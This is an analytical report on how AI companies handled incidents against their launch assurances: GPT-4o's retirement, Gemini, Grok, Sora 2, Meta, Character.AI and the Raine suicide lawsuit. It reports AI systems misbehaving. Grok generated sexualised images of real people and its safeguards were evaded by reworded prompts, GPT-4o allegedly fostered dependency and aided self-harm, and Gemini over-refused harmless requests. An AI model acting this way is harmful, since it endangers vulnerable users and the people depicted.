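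Shortly before launching GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", but it later restored the model. Some of the people who most wanted GPT-4o back may have been among those it put at risk. Responding to customers can therefore conflict with reducing harm. OpenAI restored the model only for paying users, as we would expect if companies respond most readily to customers who can take their money elsewhere.

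### Fifteen days' notice

OpenAI handled its next replacement more carefully. When it launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, it said that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-5 for three months to "compare and adapt at their own pace". In the launch post, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), OpenAI also promised to announce future retirements clearly and with "plenty of advance notice". It said the three-month limit did not affect other older models, so GPT-4o still had no end date.

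OpenAI notified developers first, emailing them about three months ahead that chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o, would close on 16 February 2026. VentureBeat reported at the time that OpenAI had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT itself. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. ChatGPT subscribers therefore got 15 days' notice and lost the model three days before developers lost the API version.

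| Model and where it was offered | Announced | Ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and seven others, ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 93 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest, API | Late 2025 | 16 February 2026 | About three months |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5, ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
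| o3, ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-4o, API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

The first argument in OpenAI's defense is usage. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had given newer models more warmth and more ways to adjust their style. Altman had said in August that how long the company supported the model would depend on usage, so this condition was not new. GPT-4o had also remained available for six months after its return, and subscribers knew that OpenAI had already tried to remove it once.

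Safety may have been a second reason. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. By then the company was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT. A company that believes a product is hurting people should not have to keep it running for three more months. But OpenAI did not give this reason in its announcement, and it let business and education customers keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That exception makes some sense if office tools posed less danger than companionship did, but less if OpenAI thought the model was unsafe in general.

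Those who objected argued that the replacements were not equivalent. They found GPT-5.2 colder, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage the relationships some of them had formed with GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. A clinical psychologist told him that some might grieve as they would for a friend. Longer notice would have given them more time to adjust, but also more time with a model that OpenAI reportedly considered hard to make safe.

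The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among the paying customers who could choose it, because OpenAI gave the share for users in general. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. That is a small minority, but a company might hesitate to give 2% of its paying customers two weeks to stop using the model.

Altman did not say how many days would count as "plenty", and OpenAI did announce the date in advance, so the company did not clearly break his promise. But 15 days was well short of the standard Turley suggested. OpenAI's current API policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Only "preview" models can get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI recommends that businesses not rely on those for critical work unless they can switch quickly. ChatGPT subscribers therefore got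 about as much notice as the minimum for a preview model. Turley may have meant only that users would get some notice, as developers do, but most readers would have expected an amount closer to what developers usually get.

OpenAI may not have met the six-month minimum notice in its written API policy either. It gave developers three months' notice for the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, compared with six for GPT-5 and o3. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI lists no such reason for these models. It may class them as specialised variants, or may have set their retirement dates before adopting the minimum.

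Journalists at ITPro and 9to5Mac noticed the tension at once and quoted Altman's August promise when they reported the retirement. OpenAI went ahead anyway, whereas in August it had reversed itself within about a day. In terms of the earlier condition, the chance of detection was equally high both times, but the loss had become small. In August OpenAI had just taken a popular model from everyone who used it, and by January most of those users had moved on.

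### Which promises could be tested

Six of the promises were specific enough, or came close enough, for an outsider to compare them with what OpenAI did.

| Promise | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offer several default personalities | April 2025 | Kept within about six months |
| Announce even subtle updates | 2 May 2025 | Often kept, but 25 days late in January 2026 |
| Explain known limitations of incremental updates | 2 May 2025 | Kept in June 2025, then mostly dropped |
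| Bring back GPT-4o for paying users | 8 August 2025 | Kept within four days |
| Give "plenty of notice" before retiring GPT-4o | 12 August 2025 | 15 days, too vague to call a breach |
| Keep GPT-5 available for three months | 12 November 2025 | Kept |

OpenAI kept the promises that customers were eagerly waiting for. It was less reliable about routine ones, where few people would notice a missing log entry, even though adding a paragraph to a release note takes almost no effort. This fits poorly with the prediction that companies keep specific promises when doing so is easy, because ease does not seem to be enough if nobody is checking.

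OpenAI withdrew GPT-5 and GPT-4o from the same product on 13 February 2026, which allows an unusually close comparison. It had promised GPT-5 users three months and gave them 93 days, but GPT-4o users, who had been promised "plenty of notice", got 15 days. The wording may not have caused this difference, since OpenAI also had stronger reasons to retire GPT-4o. It may have avoided naming a period for GPT-4o because it wanted to be free to drop the model quickly. Even so, a subscriber in November could have correctly guessed from the wording alone which model would be retired with less warning.

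## Suspended and restricted image and video tools: Gemini, Grok and Sora

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, most of the people who complained were its customers. Image and video generators can also hurt people who have never used them. The prediction about customers who can leave implies that companies will be slower to protect these people.

### Google's pause on pictures of people

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google powers up Bard with Gemini Pro and releases new AI tools* (2024). Google's launch post, *Bard's latest updates*, said the feature was "designed with responsibility in mind" and had guardrails that "seek to limit" violent, offensive or sexually explicit images. Google went further in a second post that day, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, saying it had done "extensive adversarial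 testing and red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

Outsiders couldn't check how extensive that testing had been. They could check Google's narrower assurances that it would watermark the images and had applied filters to avoid pictures of named people, but neither was related to what went wrong.

Within three weeks, users found that the chatbot, by then renamed Gemini, drew America's Founding Fathers as people of colour and produced racially diverse Nazis. Complaints rose sharply on Wednesday 21 February, and on Thursday morning Google said it would pause images of people and release "an improved version soon", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*. Users could still generate other images.

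A day later, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

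The fault therefore came from a precaution, which may explain how Google could claim extensive testing while its cofounder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing", according to Fortune (2024). Testers looking for violent or sexual images could have worked for months without asking for a picture of the Founding Fathers. In that case, Google's launch claim was true but did not help predict the failure.

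### When the feature came back

Raghavan promised to improve the feature "significantly" and test it extensively before turning it back on, but gave no date. He also promised to "take action whenever we identify an issue", a very generic assurance. The following Monday, 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a rough timeline. He told an audience in Barcelona that Google hoped to have the feature back "in the next couple of weeks, few weeks", as quoted in RTÉ's *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks*. The Star's *DeepMind chief says Google’s bungled AI faces feature is returning soon* (2024) quotes him as saying "in a very short order".

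Google announced the feature's return on 28 August (SiliconANGLE, 2024), 184 days after Hassabis spoke. If "few weeks" means four, the feature was due by 25 March and Google missed that date by about five months.

| Google's promise in February 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| 22 February: an improved version "soon" | Too vague to score |
| 23 February: extensive testing before the return | Google reported better evaluation sets and more red teaming, but outsiders can't judge how extensive they were |
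| 26 February: back in a couple of weeks, or a few | Missed by about five months |

Hassabis expressed only a hope, so his statement could leniently be called a bad forecast rather than a broken promise. It failed if scored as a specific promise. Ignoring Hassabis and considering what "significantly" and "extensive" would involve would have led an observer to a better guess.

Microsoft had kept its promise to loosen Bing's daily cap within three days, but it only had to change a number. Google had to repair the product, and eventually restored the feature with a new model, Imagen 3. A second batch of absurd pictures would have embarrassed Google far more than the late return did. This fits the prediction that companies keep specific promises when doing so requires little work and carries little risk.

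Google brought the feature back in a limited form. In *New in Gemini*, it offered the feature first in English to paying subscribers and business customers, and said more users and languages would follow. Google said the feature would not support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. These limits were much more informative than the earlier phrase "designed with responsibility in mind" because anyone with a subscription could test them.

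### What xAI said its image tool would do

xAI's launch messages were of another kind altogether. The company released Grok Imagine, which makes images and short videos, on 4 August 2025. "Spicy" was one of four options for turning an image into a video. An xAI employee had written on X that this mode "can do nudity", in a post since deleted, according to a letter from the Consumer Federation of America (2025). Musk said the tool was "optimized for maximum fun", as quoted in *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025).

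PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reports that the tool had some limits on depicting real people, such as refusing to show a pregnant Donald Trump, but that it was unclear which safeguards applied. The day after the launch, Jess Weatherbed of The Verge found that Grok produced topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time she used it, although Weatherbed had not asked for nudity. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, includes her account in its statement *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*.

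The acceptable use policy of xAI (2025), in force from that January, forbade "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation of children. These rules applied to users, and xAI did not promise in the policy that Grok would refuse such requests. Anyone who read it as a safety assurance would have badly misjudged the product.

Fourteen advocacy groups then asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Their letter acknowledged that xAI did not offer "spicy" mode for photographs users uploaded, according to EPIC (2025), a signatory. This limit mattered because users could imitate celebrities without an upload, but not a classmate or a neighbour.

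### The January complaints and xAI's response

In late December 2025, X gave Grok a photo-editing feature. Users began asking the chatbot to undress people in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or about 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them were of children, according to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*. The New York Times made its own estimate from X's data. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) combined the two estimates in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* and reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. All these figures are uncertain.

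X first responded by warning its users. At the start of January, its safety account wrote that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as other offenders, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The images of minors that Bloomberg had asked about were also taken down, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). Musk initially defended users' right to make whatever the law allowed, according to Social Media Today.

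The table lists X's later steps alongside government actions. The British dates come from Ofcom (2026), the UK's media and online safety regulator. The entries on the bans and the paywall come from a Futurism timeline.

| Date in January 2026 | X or xAI | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | | Ofcom contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January |
| 9 | Limits image editing on X to paying users; replies to Ofcom | Ofcom's deadline |
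| 11 | | Malaysia and Indonesia impose bans |
| 12 | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | Stops the Grok account on X from putting real people in revealing clothing, for paying users too | |
| 15 | | Ofcom welcomes the change and continues its investigation |

After the paywall of 9 January, subscribers on X could still use Grok to digitally undress people, and Futurism notes that Grok's separate website went on producing extreme sexual images for free. Charging probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to trace, but it also meant the company was selling access to the feature people were complaining about.

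Five days later, X went further and said it had "implemented technological measures" against such edits, which also covered premium subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). In the same announcement, X said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where these were illegal. People in other countries are left with whatever protection the general measures give them.

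By then California had also opened an inquiry. The law firm CMS, in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, attributes X's announcement to "mounting pressure" from regulators. The order of events supports that explanation, but public anger was growing over the same two weeks, so the dates alone aren't enough to separate the effects of regulatory pressure and public anger.

### Whether the block held

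Reporters soon got round Grok's safeguards. In early February, Reuters found that Grok would still sexualise pictures of people even when told that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) called the safeguards "flimsy" because they caught obvious requests but missed cleverly worded ones.

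In April, after a report by NBC, X's safety team said it prohibited users from "using our tools to undress real people". By June, WIRED had found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women among hundreds of public links on Grok's website. The material disappeared after WIRED asked about it, though neither company replied. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes both episodes.

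That article also contains the best evidence in xAI's favour. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and such images had become noticeably rarer on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter rules, a good sign that the rules had some effect. xAI's response therefore lasted, but it did not block everything. When WIRED tried similar prompts on other companies' tools, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them all. Gemini refused one but carried out another, depicting a celebrity in a giant's hand, so Google's limits on depicting real people had not fully held either.

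The company's written rules have also become more explicit. xAI now operates as SpaceXSI, and its policy that took effect on 14 August forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" (SpaceXSI, 2026). The policy still restricts what users may do, and it would be easier to hold the company to a promise about what the model will refuse.

### Where the investigations stand

Nearly a year after the complaints, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has ruled on Grok's images. In February, Ofcom announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. On 14 October it narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and said it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year. It has not issued a provisional finding. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom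 expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, it also cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images, because the law does not cover that.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) includes a detail that helps to separate the effect of legal threat from that of public outcry. While examining X's age checks, the regulator found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography. The flaw appeared only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. When Ofcom raised it, X made "immediate changes". Few people can have been protesting about such an obscure flaw, so the regulator probably prompted the changes. However, the fix presumably cost X less than removing an advertised feature would.

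The European Commission's investigation is also undecided, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed under the Digital Services Act mentions Grok as a risk. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The EU has fined X €120 million, but over matters such as its blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026.

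According to IBTimes UK, Canada's privacy commissioner found that xAI had broken privacy law by launching the tool without "appropriate safeguards from the outset", and that the company had not shown its later safeguards worked. In May, SpaceX told investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok. It also warned them, in terms xAI had not used when promoting "spicy" mode, that the chatbot's more permissive modes carried "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

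### Sora 2 and control of one's likeness

OpenAI made the most specific launch assurance of the three companies, and any user could test it. When it released Sora 2, a video generator, with a social app called Sora on 30 September 2025, it told users they would control their own likeness. It said someone else could put you in a video only if you had recorded yourself for that purpose and given them permission, and that you could later withdraw permission or remove the video.

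Unlike real people's faces, characters from films and games could appear in Sora unless their owners asked OpenAI to exclude them, and users quickly filled the app with famous cartoons. On 3 October, three days after launch, Altman wrote that rights holders would get finer control over their characters, closer to the opt-in rule for faces. OpenAI thus announced a change in rights holders' favour on an issue where it had promised them very little.

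The rule on likeness also had a gap. The app blocked videos of living public figures who had not opted in, but allowed videos of historical figures. Users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and on 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused depictions of him at the estate's request. OpenAI said that representatives of other historical figures could also ask it to exclude them. Each family had to ask separately, and those without lawyers or a famous name may not have known they could.

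The promise to living people also failed at least once. The actor Bryan Cranston found that users had generated his voice and likeness without his consent, and he took the matter to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, in a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its guardrails. It did not argue that he had misread the promise. A company that has given a specific assurance should respond this way, although a well-known actor with union support would be hard to ignore even without one.

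In March 2026, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app. OpenAI did not present the closure as a response to complaints about likeness or copyright, so it shouldn't count as incident handling. Because of the closure, nobody can say whether the new rules would have lasted.

### What best explains the differences

| | Gemini | Grok | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
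| Assurance at launch | Mostly generic, with a specific filter on named people | Advertised nudity; rules addressed to users | Specific on living people's likeness, weak on copyright and the dead |
| Speed | One day after complaints spread | Seven days from Bloomberg's report to the paywall, twelve to the wider block | Three days after launch on copyright, 16 on King |
| Depth | Suspended all pictures of people | Paywall, then a block on one kind of edit | Changed rules and kept the app running |
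| Durability | Six months, then a return with limits | Still in place but leaky | Cut short by the app's closure |

Public outcry preceded each of these responses and was probably the main influence on their timing, but it does not explain how far each company went. Grok's images caused more serious harm than Gemini's and drew complaints from more governments, yet Google stopped Gemini from generating a whole category of images within a day, while X began by putting image generation behind a paywall.

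Legal threat is a weaker general explanation, because Google faced no known investigation yet acted fastest and most broadly. It looks stronger in the Grok case, where X extended its block to paying customers only after two countries had imposed bans and Ofcom had opened a case. OpenAI's concessions also went to people who could plausibly sue: film studios, a famous estate and a star with union support.

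The launch statements varied in how well they predicted the companies' later responses. Google's generic language was no help in forecasting a six-month suspension. OpenAI's specific promise did suggest that it would treat an unauthorised video of a living person as a fault, but the company acted sooner on copyright, where it had offered much less. xAI's launch message was arguably the most informative, though it wasn't a safety assurance. By advertising nudity and "maximum fun", xAI signalled the reluctance to restrict sexual images that it later showed.

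What each company stood to lose by acting seems to explain its response better than any of these factors. Google gave up one part of a new feature, which was producing pictures that nobody at the company wanted to defend. For xAI, acting meant restricting the permissiveness it was selling. xAI's history supports this explanation. In July 2025, it froze Grok's account on the day the chatbot praised Hitler. The company and its owner were the same the following January, but the complaints then concerned a feature that was largely doing what users asked. Most of the victims were not customers, and paying customers were the last to lose the feature.

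That is a judgement about three cases, which can't settle much. Even if the companies' response speeds had exactly matched the strength of their assurances, chance alone would produce that result one time in six, because three companies can finish in six possible orders. In fact, Google responded faster than OpenAI despite giving a vaguer assurance, and the delays are measured from different starting points. The failures also differed in kind. An inaccurate picture of George Washington, a sexualised photograph of a child and an insulting video of a dead civil rights leader would call for different responses from the same company, whatever it had said at launch.

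## What court filings and leaked documents show about knowledge at launch

When Google wrote that it had tested Gemini's image tool extensively, outsiders could not see whether the people who approved that sentence believed it. A company can publish the same launch post whether it missed a fault or knew about it and accepted it. The difference matters for forecasting how the company will respond to a failure. If the failure surprises the company, it has reason to fix it at once. If the company knew and launched anyway, it had already decided that a fix wasn't worth making, and it will probably wait until outsiders give it a stronger reason to act.

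Lawsuits and leaks can sometimes show which of these happened, but the strength of their evidence varies greatly. An allegation is a claim that a plaintiff can file without proving it. A document is a text whose origin someone has confirmed, though it may be one page out of thousands. A finding is what a judge or jury concludes after hearing evidence from both sides. If the defendant in an American case asks for dismissal early on, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy. None of the rulings below is a finding about what a company knew when it launched a chatbot.

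### Meta's safeguards and its internal rulebook

Meta launched a set of chatbots with personalities on 27 September 2023. Axios' *Meta debuts new AI assistant and chatbots* (2023) noted that Meta described its safeguards in a post the same day. In that post, *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023), Meta said that experts had spent thousands of hours stress-testing the models, that software would filter out harmful replies, and that training on safety guidelines made the chatbots less likely to give answers "potentially harmful or inappropriate for all ages".

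Also that day, Senator Ed Markey sent Meta a letter urging it to pause the release until it understood the effect on young users (Office of Senator Markey, 2023). Meta told him it was building in safeguards before launch and that its AI features offered ways to have fun for everyone, "teens included". In October, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, was more guarded, saying the company "can't guarantee" the chatbots would never say something unwelcome, according to Bloomberg News' *Meta's Clegg Working to Prevent 'Inappropriate' Replies from New AI Chatbots* (2023).

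In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's roughly 200-page internal rules for its chatbots. The rules allowed the chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. According to the Reuters story carried by Global News, Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, and the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. PC Gamer quoted a Meta representative who called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies".

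Unlike an allegation, the document is direct evidence of Meta's rules, but it does not prove that Meta's launch statement was insincere. It shows what the rules allowed in 2025, and the passage about children may not have existed in September 2023. The rules also described what staff should tolerate, which was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. And Meta had promised only that bad answers would be less likely. Still, a parent who had read the launch post would not have guessed that several departments could let such a rule through. Meta says the rule was a mistake, which is possible, but that would mean the review process failed, and that process was part of what Meta was asking the public to trust.

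Willison (2025), in *15th August 2025*, called rulebooks like this some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave. They may also help predict how a company will handle incidents. Staff have no reason to report a reply as a fault if the rules permit it, so a reader of the rulebook would have predicted that Meta would do nothing until outsiders complained.

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with users registered as minors, and that employees had raised concerns. Meta restricted such role-play on minors' accounts after the newspaper approached it. It deleted the passages about children only after Reuters sent questions in August. Senator Markey criticised that delay in another letter. Two weeks after the Reuters story, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with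 teenagers, and would temporarily limit which characters they could use. In October it announced controls for parents, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

No court has ruled on whether the 2023 assurances were honest. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay states up to $17.1 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. But the states' claims were about social media addiction, so the deal is weak evidence of what Meta knew about its chatbots.

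### Character.AI and the end of open-ended chat for minors

Two former Google engineers founded the start-up Character.AI, which lets people talk to characters that other users have created. Its chat window always showed a notice that everything the characters said was made up. The notice warned users about false statements but not about becoming attached to a character.

In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that her son had formed an intense emotional relationship with one of the chatbots. In a petition filed with the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026), her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company on such claims. The suit also alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders because of safety concerns. If this is true,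 the founders had heard the objection before their company existed. But Google's concerns were about a general-purpose chatbot, and a warning that a technology is risky is much weaker evidence than knowledge that it will harm a particular group of users.

Character.AI gave a generic answer, that it took its users' safety very seriously, but it also promised more specific measures. It said it would remind users that the chatbot was not a real person, notify them after an hour of use, and change the model to reduce suggestive content for minors. In December it introduced a separate model for teenagers.

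In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The court also treated the app as a product, which let the family argue it was defective, and allowed the claims against Google to go ahead, according to *AI Product Liability* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. The court made both decisions at a stage when judges take the allegations as true.

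On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day in the meantime. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and acknowledged concerns about how such chat affects teenagers even when content filters work. This was a significant concession, since most of its earlier fixes had been filters. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered several AI companies, including Character.AI, to hand over information about the risks to minors.

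The lawsuits probably mattered too, although Character.AI did not give them as the reason. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with the mother and several other families, on undisclosed terms. The settlements mean those cases will end without a finding about what the founders knew, and many internal documents that a trial would have exposed may never become public.

### How long OpenAI tested GPT-4o

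OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The company said it had built safety into the model by design and that more than 70 outside experts had tested it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly that September and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions and gave him practical help in ending his life.

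The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that Altman moved the launch forward to beat a Google event by a day, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. The complaint cites press reports for the one-week claim, mainly a July 2024 Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted. The article was based on three anonymous sources and an interview with a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks.

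The table compares several of the lawyers' claims with that article and with the documents they quote.

| Claim in *Raine* | Kind of evidence | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI squeezed safety evaluation into one week | Allegation based on press reports | OpenAI's representative confirmed the week but said it was long enough |
| Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time | Allegation | The Post's sources described pressure to meet a date that leaders had set, but not this |
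| After the launch, the engineer William Saunders described "rushed and not very solid" safety work | Saunders's own statement | Saunders had resigned in February 2024, before the tests took place |
| The launch triggered an exodus, starting with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever | Inference from dates | Sutskever had been absent since November 2023 |
| GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in longer dialogues | OpenAI's document | OpenAI published the figures in August 2025, so they do not show what it knew in May 2024 |

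The Post's article is nonetheless damaging to OpenAI. One source told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process". The representative admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House rigorous testing, so the episode is relevant to whether it kept that promise.

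But the rushed testing is only weakly relevant to Adam Raine's death. The tests were for dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI would probably have learned nothing from a second week of them about how the model would treat a suicidal teenager. Employees also expected the model to pass. According to the representative, executives had agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already checked.

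Later complaints do not add independent confirmation. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeat the one-week claim and the remark about the party, which goes back to a single anonymous source. The *Lines* complaint also attributes to Sutskever a description of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". That description would be relevant to how far to trust an OpenAI announcement, but it does not show what a test of GPT-4o found.

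OpenAI's written rules are better evidence. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, it replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec. OpenAI now told the model to give people with mental health problems space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care, but still forbade the model to encourage it.

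The Raines' lawyers see these changes as a deliberate trade of safety for engagement. A more innocent explanation is that a flat refusal can leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. The motive is only alleged, but the rules were public in launch week, and they were a better guide to ChatGPT's later behavior than the launch post. The rules implied that ChatGPT would suggest getting help and then keep talking, and between them the two sides say it did both.

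On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and that it had learned this "over time". The family's lawyers concede that they don't know whether OpenAI discovered this before the launch or in the months after. But Microsoft had publicly blamed long sessions for Bing's behaviour in February 2023, and Bing ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI therefore had good reason to test long conversations before releasing GPT-4o, whether or not it did.

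### OpenAI's answer, its new controls and the state of the cases

In its 25 November 2025 answer to the family's complaint, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product and said its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI had ignored evidence that it "rushed to market without full testing", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

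OpenAI changed the product much sooner than it answered the suit. The family had asked for mandatory age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. OpenAI said at once that it was planning parental controls, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). It released them on 29 September, 34 days after the suit. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT and applying stricter settings, including limits on romantic role-play, to anyone who seemed under 18. Adults it mistook for minors could prove their age.

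OpenAI delivered one of the family's three requests and a weaker form of another. The speed suggests it had begun work on parental controls before the suit, but it had said nothing about them at GPT-4o's launch 15 months earlier. OpenAI later said it was developing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, the kind of test the family says was missing.

On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California coordinated the *Raine* case with 11 others and stayed them all until a trial judge could be assigned. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge ruled on the suit's overlap with the state cases and did not decide the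 facts.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed complaints against OpenAI on 14 October, following one from Florida in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, a kind of deception that consumer-protection law covers. They also allege that it still does too little to find out which users are children. Private plaintiffs filed four suits the same day, and their lawyers expect the suits to join the coordinated cases.

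### How long each company took

| | Meta | Character.AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest warning on record | Markey's letter on launch day, September 2023; staff concerns reported in April 2025 | Google's earlier refusal to release the founders' chatbot (alleged) | Staff complaints about rushed tests for catastrophic risks, spring 2024 |
| Harm or risk to minors becomes public | April 2025 | October 2024 | August 2025 |
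| Strongest restriction for minors | Suspension of characters, announced January 2026 | End of open-ended chat, November 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025; age estimates, January 2026 |
| Time from publicity to that restriction | 9 months | 13 months | 1 month for controls, 5 for age estimates |

OpenAI appears to have acted fastest, but it also did the least. Teenagers could still talk freely to ChatGPT, whereas Character.AI withdrew its main feature from them. Character.AI's chief executive said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, so the company had relatively little to lose by doing this.

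The choice of starting point also makes the companies that got into trouble later look better. Anyone in the industry could have read about the Character.AI lawsuit in October 2024, six months before Adam Raine died. Counting from October 2024, OpenAI took 11 months to introduce parental controls, Character.AI took 13 to end open-ended chat, and Meta took 15 to announce its suspension. The three decisions were also not independent, because the companies faced the same regulators and watched one another's cases.

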